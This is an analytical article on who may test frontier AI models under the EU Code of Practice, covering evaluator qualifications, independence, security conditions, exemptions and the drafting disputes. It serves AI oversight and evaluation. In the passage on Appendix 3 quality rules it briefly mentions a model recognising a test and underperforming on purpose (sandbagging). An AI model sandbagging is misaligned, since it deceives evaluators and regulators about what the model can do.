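# Who may test a frontier AI model under the EU Code of Practice: evaluator qualifications, security conditions and developer discretion

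## What the Code asks for when outsiders test a model

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. One of its three chapters covers safety and security and applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and to give outsiders further access once the model is on the market. Both commitments have exceptions, and the developer has considerable discretion over who the outsiders are.

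### The duty in the AI Act

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Examples include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these models are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their developers, which the Act calls "providers", have extra duties. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products and services that depend on the model.

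In practice, the amount of computation used in training serves as a cruder dividing line. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above it. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

Article 55 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) puts four duties on the developers of these models. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it to expose its weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

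None of these duties mentions outsiders, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does not read the article as letting a developer's own staff do all the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, calls the involvement of external evaluators a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, cites the second of the four duties, and refers to the Code for the specifics. The detailed obligation to use outsiders, with its conditions and exceptions, therefore comes from the Code, and its force depends on the Code's legal standing.

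### How a voluntary code comes to matter

Under Article 55, a developer may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, meaning a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign and adhere to the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other methods. A developer that has signed the Code and relies on it to demonstrate compliance is a signatory.

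Signing is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55, regulators assume that a provider has complied if it follows harmonised standards, but this "presumption of conformity" does not extend to codes. Some commentary overstates the Code's effect, including CSET's, which described the Code as offering that presumption to signatories that adhere to it.

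The Code gives a signatory no immunity if it appoints an evaluator and completes every step, but the AI Office still thinks the testing was too weak to reveal the risk. With a presumption in its favour, the developer could point to the completed evaluation and leave the regulator to show what was wrong with it. Signatories also accept, in the chapter's recitals, that its measures are to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so following the wording in a way that defeats that aim would be a poor defence.

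A developer that does not sign the Code remains under the Act and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It is unclear whether means without any outside evaluator could be adequate, since the article does not mention outsiders. There are signs that regulators will use the Code as the standard anyway. CSET expected it to signal the depth and rigour that regulators want from everyone. More recently, the lawyer Mätzler inferred from the AI Office's first formal questions to developers that the Office expects them either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in some other way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026). This is only one practitioner's reading, though Mätzler represents such companies.

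The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though the postponement led to some talk of the whole law being delayed.

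### Who has signed

Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the Code. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and some smaller firms. Many of the smaller firms do not build models near the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter has little or no bearing on them.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". For transparency and copyright xAI must therefore satisfy the Commission by other means, but on outside testing it has taken on the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

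Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He did not single out external evaluation in that remark, but the complaint could apply to it, since Article 55 does not mention it. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese developers, and prominent ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's later list. Any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must still meet the Act's duties, but the Code's terms for outside testing do not bind it directly.

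### Why bring in outsiders

A model evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators may ask the model questions with known answers, run trials to measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with its help, attack its safeguards (red-teaming), or set it long tasks in a simulated environment. For every model within the chapter's scope, signatories must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. An evaluation is external when the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

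Suppose a developer's staff want to know whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. They ask it a few hundred written questions in an ordinary chat window, and because it gets many of them wrong, they conclude that the risk is low. An outside virologist, knowing that novices mostly fail in the lab, where cultures die for reasons that textbooks leave out, might instead show the model notes from failed experiments, let it search the literature, and give it several attempts. If the model then finds the faults, the first test failed to draw out everything it could do, an error specialists call under-elicitation.

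A good internal team could catch this too, and the chapter requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation in their own tests. But a second team with different training is less likely to share the first team's blind spots, which is the case for using outsiders. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, makes this point in asking companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees.

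A developer that finds a serious risk in its own model may have to postpone the release, so the people judging the evidence have an interest in the result. CSET wrote in 2025 that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies examined reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. That figure describes practice before the Code took hold, so it is stronger evidence of why the drafters wanted outside evaluators than of how developers behave today.

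The value of outside testing still depends on its terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could miss the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than people. An evaluator that has too little access, or that depends on the company's goodwill for the job, may write a reassuring report that readers believe because it came from an outsider.

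### Two routes for outsiders

Outsiders can test a model under the Code in two ways. The first, pre-market evaluation, is covered in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter and is part of the full risk assessment that a developer who has signed the Code must complete at least before placing a model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable; if they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Independent external evaluators must also test the model for the systemic risk in question, alongside the developer's own tests. The developer takes their results into account, but it makes the decision itself, and the evaluators cannot veto a release. It must explain to the AI Office whether and how their input informed its decision.

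"Pre-market" is a convenient but slightly too narrow label, because the developer must repeat the full assessment for a model already on the market after certain later changes.

The other route is post-market access, under Measure 3.5. The developer gives an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the released model so that they can help monitor it. The purpose is to learn whether a risk that looked acceptable at release is still acceptable, since people find new uses for a model, and new ways around its safeguards, long after the first assessment. The developer chooses among applicants using selection criteria that it must publish.

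| | Pre-market evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Post-market access (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| When | During the full risk assessment, at least before the model goes on the market | While the model is on the market |
| Who selects the evaluators | The developer appoints them | The developer selects them under criteria it publishes |
| What the developer provides | Adequate access, information, time and other resources for the evaluation | Adequate free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, with their chains of thought where available |

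The chain of thought listed in the table is the working that many models write out before they answer, which companies often hide from ordinary users. The version with the fewest safeguards may be a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators want this version because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who got around them. On the pre-market route, adequate access can also include the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, when the evaluation requires them. Heightened access means access of these kinds, beyond ordinary prompting.

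Neither route applies to a given risk if the developer can treat the model as similarly safe or safer compared with one already assessed. The pre-market route also does not apply if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one.

### The three tests

For pre-market evaluation, independence is not enough. The evaluator must also be "adequately qualified", and Appendix 3.5 has three tests for this:

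- The evaluator must have significant expertise in the field of the systemic risk, together with technical skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It must have appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place.
- It must have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to such information.

Measure 3.5, which covers the post-market route, does not repeat these tests. Evaluators must still be independent and external, but the developer otherwise sets and publishes its own criteria, which the text requires only to be "suitable". The developer may set different criteria for the ordinary released model and for the version with fewer safeguards.

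The chapter sets up no licensing body for evaluators and no official register of those that pass. A developer preparing a release must judge for itself whether an organisation that will look for faults in its product has enough expertise and appropriate security. In July 2026 the AI Office put a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission says the views in the resulting report are current and may change as the field develops. Until some such system is in use, the Code's three short tests do not by themselves settle who decides whether an evaluator passes or on what terms it then works.

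## Three views on who should set the terms

Who should set the terms of outside testing took up much of the Code's drafting. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position paper for the European think tank interface, considered mandatory outside assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the process. Developers and their trade bodies wanted the company to decide whether to use outsiders, which ones, and on what conditions. Their opponents wanted outside testing as the default and a public body to vet the testers. More recently, other critics have argued that better terms alone will achieve little, because testing organisations are too close to the industry or look at too few kinds of harm.

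### The developer should decide

The most detailed case for this view is Microsoft's five-page paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The company's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside testing but leave the decision to the developer.

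Part of the legal argument was over how to read Recital 114 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. The recital mentions both internal and external testing "as appropriate", which Microsoft read as permission to choose. DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, took the same position when the third draft came out. Its policy director, Elias Papadopoulos, said that third-party assessment was not an obligation in the Act and "unfortunately remains in the new draft" (Kroet, 2025, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). The recital does treat the two kinds of testing as alternatives, but it does not specify who judges what is appropriate. A regulator could reasonably conclude that internal testing alone is inappropriate for the riskiest models.

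Microsoft's other objections were practical. It wrote that few people outside the companies can assess systemic risks in a frontier model, that the science and standards of evaluation are "nascent", and that the criteria for telling whether an outside test is valid are still in development. With so few evaluators to choose from, a developer may spend weeks of its safety team's time supporting a test whose result it cannot trust. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, added that mandatory assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. For example, if three companies finished models in the same month and each needed a serious biology trial that only two groups could run, one release would have to wait for reasons unrelated to its risk.

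Immature standards also make it hard to say who is qualified. The third draft proposed credentials for evaluators. Microsoft objected that such credentials, for example a doctorate, describe one type of assessor without any evidence that this type does better work, and that fixing norms early would reduce "openness to a diversity of assessor profiles". The objection is fair, because some of the people best at breaking a model's safeguards learned as hobbyists or by testing corporate networks, and a rule written around academic biologists would exclude them. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), a shorter paper from February, similarly argued that detailed requirements risk "locking in" current methods of risk assessment when developers should be inventing more rigorous ones.

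The developer's claim to set the terms is strongest on security. The Code's second draft expected developers to give outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing budget, and "non-restrictive" access to the model. Microsoft replied that the still-evolving norm was to admit select assessors "under strict guidelines and with security and confidentiality restrictions in place". CCIA (2024), a technology industry lobby group, said more generally that the draft would jeopardise trade secrets and that some of its measures "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models".

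If a criminal takes over the account of an evaluator who has access to a helpful-only version of a model, the criminal can get answers to questions the public version refuses. The Act makes the developer responsible for the model's cybersecurity, so the developer has good reason to want a say in who gets access and under what precautions.

Microsoft therefore proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only when the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacks the in-house expertise to assess them, and the developer can find qualified assessors. The condition about in-house expertise would have restricted outside assessment the most, because companies that build the most capable models tend to employ large evaluation teams and could nearly always say they had enough expertise. Microsoft also wanted credit for looser forms of collaboration,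 such as outside contributions to tests that the developer runs itself, and bug bounties, which pay people to find and report flaws.

The problem with this view is that an unwelcome finding can harm the same company that bears the risk of a leak. The company may demand tighter security because it fears a leak or because it wants to keep out an evaluator whose last report was unfavourable, and someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell which reason applies.

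### Outside testing by default, with public vetting

Soder and Oueslati start from that conflict of interest. They point out that assessors have great freedom in how they test a general-purpose model, which gives a biased assessor many ways to reach a convenient answer. A developer that relies on its own tests both designs them and judges the results. Soder and Oueslati cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where the profit motive undermined honest checking. The examples support their argument less than they suppose, because Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, whom the companies paid and who approved the accounts for years. Using an outside assessor doesn't solve the problem if the company picks a pliable one. However, their proposal goes further than requiring an outsider.

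Under this default, a developer must obtain an outside assessment unless it has searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. The exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but the developer must show that the shortage applies to each model. Soder and Oueslati also expect the default to reduce the shortage, because people will found evaluation organisations and train staff only if they can count on customers, and they can't count on them if the Code merely encourages outside assessment. They want the AI Office and the member states to help with grants, competitions and other funding, and to consider building up government testing bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute.

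The AI Office would also oversee a scheme to accredit evaluators, with standards for competence, independence and organisational integrity. The four-week rule needs something like this to work, because otherwise the developer decides whether candidates are qualified, and a company that wants no evaluator can find fault with each of them until the time is up. Under accreditation, it would have to explain why none of the approved evaluators was suitable. Soder and Oueslati also want the scheme to produce evaluators whom developers can trust with commercially sensitive details. They do not say who would pay the evaluator or whether the developer could still choose among the approved ones.

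Soder and Oueslati point out that EU product law requires third-party assessment of syringes and boilers, and ask how general-purpose models can be exempt. Boilers are a weaker comparison because engineers know how a boiler fails and what pressure it must withstand, so an accredited inspector can apply a fixed test. There is no equally settled test for whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, and Microsoft's objection that standards are immature is strongest here. Soder and Oueslati have a better precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which subjects the largest platforms to outside scrutiny every year. The EU imposed that duty even though the platforms' technology is sensitive and few organisations had experience of assessing it.

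Soder and Oueslati also deny that mandatory testing would hold back European innovation. Most European firms that profit from AI will build products on other companies' models. A car maker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small firm that wants to use a large developer's model usually has to accept the terms on offer. An independent assessment would give the small firm information it could not get on its own. The two argue that smaller model developers would benefit too, because such companies cannot afford in-house specialists in everything from cybersecurity to disinformation, and a larger market for evaluation would lower the price. However, a small firm choosing a model would learn little from an assessment if a confidentiality agreement kept the findings between the evaluator and the developer.

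The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also lobbied for the Code to prescribe testing by qualified, independent third parties, an aim it declared in the German register under *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke* (2025). Since the Code was drafted, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) has called for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". The funding would be a useful addition to interface's plan, because an evaluator paid by a clearinghouse has less reason to please the company whose model it is testing. The AI Office's July 2026 proposal for scoring evaluators is also a partial step towards public vetting.

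### Doubts about the evaluators

Public vetting helps only if there are suitable candidates. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the leading candidates lack the kind of independence the public could be expected to accept. He examines the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter of September 2026 asked companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found the same names recurring on the staff lists and boards of the Forum's twelve member organisations. He also found funding from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Wealthy people who finance such charities have also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

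One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET, a programme director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and a co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman counts the last three organisations as part of the same philanthropic network. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Dattani was earlier a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce.

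Bak-Coleman judges them by METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider, given the full details of a conflict, would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He invites readers to apply this test to an imaginary case in which a charity stands between the oil companies BP and Shell and their inspectors. He expects the reply that certain donors have transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles, or that certain former employees have sold their shares. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks from outside, whatever the motives of the people in it.

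Bak-Coleman's first post contains no case in which money or a career plan softened a finding, so it gives grounds for suspicion but does not show bias. He also does not discuss how requiring strict independence could reduce outside testing. Many of the people who can get the most out of a frontier model learned to do so inside the companies or in the non-profit field he describes. If a rule excluded all of them, developers would find it easier to say that no qualified evaluator was available, and under the Code a developer that fails to appoint an evaluator may go without one.

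Still, he has found a real gap. The Code's definition of independence covers the evaluator's ties to the developer, but not those of a donor who funds the evaluator and holds shares in the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to AEF-1, the standard that the Forum wrote for its own field.

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* reaches a similar verdict, though it takes the risk of extinction seriously, while Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks. The essay complains that evaluation, the flagship project of people who fear extinction, has ended up helping the AI companies. It names Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as the most notable evaluators. The last is a government body, so public ownership of evaluators would not satisfy every critic in this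 camp.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation that Bak-Coleman treats as an exception among the Forum's members, worries more about what evaluators study than about who pays them. In a September 2026 article, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a poorly built assessment system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". Their example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An employer could hire a competent, honest auditor and comply in full without making job applicants any better off.

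The organisation's European office had made a similar objection to the Code itself. When the third draft appeared, its programme director Laura Lazaro Cabrera told Kroet that even the most serious risks to fundamental rights "would remain optional" for developers to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that treating these risks as optional misread the Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU fundamental-rights law.

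This matters for outside evaluation because the risks a signatory identifies determine what evaluators must test for. If a signatory doesn't identify discrimination as a systemic risk of its model, for example, no outside evaluator has to look for it, however independent or well equipped.

Other writers have raised doubts about access. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results are useful once companies let evaluators in.

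### From the first draft to the final text

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Its Sub-Measure 17.1, quoted in full in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, committed developers to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators. The testing would follow AI Office guidance where any existed, and could include a review of evidence gathered by the developer. The AI Office could therefore both test models and issue guidance on testing. The measure contained no exemptions, but it set no qualifications for evaluators and did not define "sufficient". The Decoder wondered whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models, and noted that any tester would need frontier-level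 skill and would have to keep its findings confidential.

The second draft, of 19 December 2024, provoked the complaints about "non-restrictive" access and trade secrets. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a number of large developers said they would not sign it. This was a serious threat because the Code is voluntary. If the main companies had refused to sign, the Commission would have had to judge each one's compliance separately or write common rules of its own.

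The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It provided for outside assessment both before and after release. Judging by Microsoft's objections, it also proposed qualifications for assessors and stressed giving them full (white-box) or partial (grey-box) access to a model's inner workings. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) summarised the change as a narrowing of third-party evaluations, with a grace period until November 2025.

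Groups that favoured outside testing disagreed on whether this was progress. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment, although it found the safeguards as a whole much weaker than in the first draft. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, objected to a "retreat from default third-party evaluation", as it recounts in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Both can be right if they used different baselines. The Ada Lovelace Institute was comparing the clause with the second draft, but any set of exceptions looks like a retreat from the plain commitment in the first.

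Industry also remained unhappy. CCIA's policy manager, Boniface de Champris, told Kroet that "serious issues remain", including "burdensome external risk assessments". Twelve European digital associations called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in an open letter. The letter dwelt on the amount of reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code. Kroet's (2025) *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* covered that letter and a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the text.

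Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions "earlier discussions about removing the independent external evaluation requirement", but doesn't say who wanted to remove it or how close they came. The idea seems to have been dropped by 24 June 2025. *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a revised draft that kept third-party evaluators and set out conditions for using internal teams. The draft also broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes.

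The next day a coalition that included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for mandatory third-party testing and an AI safety unit of 100 staff, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* shows that they mainly criticized the March version.

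The final text of July 2025 kept the commitment, with two exemptions. The table compares it with what the various parties had asked for.

| Demand | Who made it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation optional | Microsoft, DOT Europe | No. The developer must arrange it unless an exemption applies |
| None needed if the model adds no risk | Microsoft | Largely yes, through the exemption for similarly safe or safer models |
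| None needed if the developer has enough expertise of its own | Microsoft | No |
| None needed if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | Microsoft; Soder and Oueslati, after a four-week search | Yes, after a search |
| Security and confidentiality conditions for evaluators | Microsoft | Yes, as part of the test of who is qualified |
| Accreditation of evaluators under the AI Office | Soder and Oueslati | No |
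| Fundamental-rights risks mandatory | Center for Democracy and Technology | Not among the four risks that every signatory must consider |

Industry lost the main argument, over whether external testing should be required, but won many of the details. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external testing under certain conditions. The final text requires it unless the developer qualifies for an exemption, and having a large in-house team does not qualify. In return, the developer appoints the evaluator and judges whether it meets the security and confidentiality criteria. The text also accepts expertise other than a doctorate. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the required expertise as academic or professional.

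The software industry association BSA welcomed the Code's treatment of trade secrets and the "additional flexibility" (Agence Europe, *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the text simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts, but still objected to very extensive and vaguely worded assessment duties. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act, told IAPP that developers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code" (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

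Supporters of mandatory testing got external testing as the default, with an exemption that depends on a search for evaluators. They did not get accreditation, which would have stopped a developer from deciding for itself that no candidate was qualified, and the AI Office no longer appears as a model tester, as it did in the first draft. Those who wanted the Code to cover a wider range of harms got less. Benifei credited legislators with securing important provisions on fundamental rights, but WITNESS thought private-sector interests had prevailed over civil society's requests for stronger protections. Nobody seems to have pressed the question of who funds the evaluators, and the final text does not address it.

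### Where the views still part

All sides want competent evaluators but disagree about who should certify their competence. Microsoft's April 2025 claim that there are few of them is somewhat dated, since the AI Evaluator Forum alone now has twelve member organisations. But twelve is still a small number when divided by speciality, because skill at making a model find software flaws is of little use in judging its advice on growing a virus. If Bak-Coleman is right that evaluators share funders and staff, a developer that hires two of them may also get a less independent second opinion than it appears to. An accrediting body would have to decide whether such ties disqualify an evaluator, and interface's proposal does not settle that, because it lists independence among its standards without defining it.

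Soder and Oueslati disagree less with Microsoft about security. They accept that evaluators must protect sensitive material, but they want a public scheme to establish that an evaluator can do so, whereas Microsoft would leave this to each company. A public standard would prevent a developer from setting stricter requirements for one unwelcome applicant. It could not remove all discretion, because precautions that suit someone who sends prompts to a released model are far too weak for someone who handles its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Strict requirements may also favour the organisations that Bak-Coleman distrusts, because an evaluator with rich donors can pay for a secure facility more easily than a university group or a rights organisation can.

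The parties disagree more sharply about the exemptions. Soder and Oueslati would have allowed only one, for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. The Code also exempts similarly safe or safer models, so a developer must judge its own model's risk to show that nobody else needs to test for it. Microsoft sees this as a sensible way to reserve scarce expertise for the models that need it. Anyone who distrusts the developer's own tests has reason to object, because the exemption relies on them. If Bak-Coleman is right, though, a skipped evaluation may do less damage than a compromised one, because readers who learn that no outsider tested a model know to be careful, but they can't distinguish a friendly evaluator's reassuring report from any other.

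The three views also differ over who should check these decisions and when. Under accreditation, the AI Office would examine evaluators before any developer hired one. Microsoft preferred to rely on the reports that developers send to the AI Office when they release a model. The Code is closer to Microsoft's position, because the developer chooses the evaluator or claims the exemption, and the model may already be on sale by the time the AI Office reads the explanation.

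## Who counts as qualified and independent

A developer preparing a release must appoint "independent external" evaluators who are "adequately qualified". Appendix 3.5 sets out the qualification requirement, and the glossary defines "independent external". Both leave some terms undefined, which gives the developer much of its freedom to accept or refuse a candidate.

### Expertise in the risk and in testing models

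Samwald and colleagues write that an evaluator must have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations".

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, and every signatory must consider at least four risks. A developer whose new model is clearly more capable than its last one in all of these risk areas may therefore need several evaluators, or one large organisation with separate teams.

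Neither a virologist who has never tested a model nor a machine-learning engineer who knows no virology qualifies. Few people have both kinds of training, so it matters whether two organisations can qualify by combining their expertise. The glossary describes an independent external evaluator as "a natural or legal person", meaning one individual or one organisation, which suggests that each must qualify alone. But Appendix 3.4, which deals with evaluation teams, requires only that the team as a whole combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A university laboratory and a small evaluation company working together would serve the Code's purpose as well as one firm that employed both kinds of specialist. A developer that wanted to refuse them could still assess the partners separately and find both unqualified.

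The Code does not define "significant", but "experienced" could cause newcomers more trouble. In the glossary, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the evaluator's experience must be with the most capable models. Anyone can get some of that experience by testing commercially available models, but experience with a helpful-only version or a model's activations usually requires earlier access from a developer. A developer that required this kind of experience would limit the field to organisations that developers had already given access.

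The work itself is a better guide to how much skill is enough. All of Appendix 3 applies to outside evaluators, including its quality rules. Their results must be reproducible and must hold in the real world as well as in the test. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, which can mean training the model further, connecting it to tools, or giving it more computation for each answer. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). A group that can do all this for the risk in question is technically skilled enough, but even a well-known group is not if it can only run a published questionnaire.

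### What the list of qualifications settles

Appendix 3.4 is more concrete. It applies to the teams that conduct model evaluations, whether they are the developer's staff or outsiders, and it gives three "indicative qualifications":

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or research or engineering experience of equal weight, in a subject relevant to the risk;
- having developed a published way of evaluating models for the risk, if the method is widely used or has passed peer review;
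- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, comparable experience from study or from a neighbouring field.

Any one of these is enough. The list largely addresses Microsoft's complaint about credentials, since a self-taught specialist in breaking safeguards can cite engineering experience. The allowance for new fields helps most with loss of control, where few people have spent three years in a directly relevant job, so a background in computer security may have to count.

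Because the list is only indicative, a team may be good enough without any of these qualifications, or fall short despite having one. The wording of the appendices gives developers more room to refuse a team that falls short in this way, because Appendix 3.4 refers to "relevant domain knowledge" while Appendix 3.5 seems to set a higher standard for outsiders. For example, one developer could accept a microbiologist's new doctorate on plant viruses as relevant to biological risk and appoint her. Another could reply that she lacks significant expertise in the human pathogens a terrorist would want. It would be hard to show from the text that either developer was wrong.

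The Code also doesn't specify how many members of a team need such a qualification. The appendix refers to the teams "responsible for conducting" the evaluations, so a virologist who sits on the organisation's board but doesn't work on the project should not count. The developer need not look closely at whether enough people are doing the work, since it may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate.

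The same vagueness allows a developer to appoint an underqualified evaluator. A strong candidate that is rejected may complain in public, but nobody has an obvious reason to complain when the developer and a weak evaluator are both satisfied with the arrangement. The main check is the developer's duty to explain its choice to the AI Office.

### Independent of whom

The glossary defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

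Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is "the minimum required", not a list of examples as it would be in most legal texts. An evaluator therefore needs both a contract that protects its conclusions and a conflict-of-interest policy, however honest its staff are. A small academic group used to informal collaboration could fail this requirement, though it could fix the problem in a week.

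The contract and the policy address control, but they do not remove dependence. If an evaluator's contract forbids the developer to change its report, but the evaluator would close if the developer stopped paying, the evaluator meets the second part of the definition but not the first.

The Code does not define "associates" either. The term plainly covers a company that the developer owns. It is less clear whether it covers a parent company, or a cloud provider that holds a large stake in the developer and also funds the evaluator. Signatories accept that the Code's purpose governs its interpretation, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity. The definition of independence does not cover ties with the developer's competitors.

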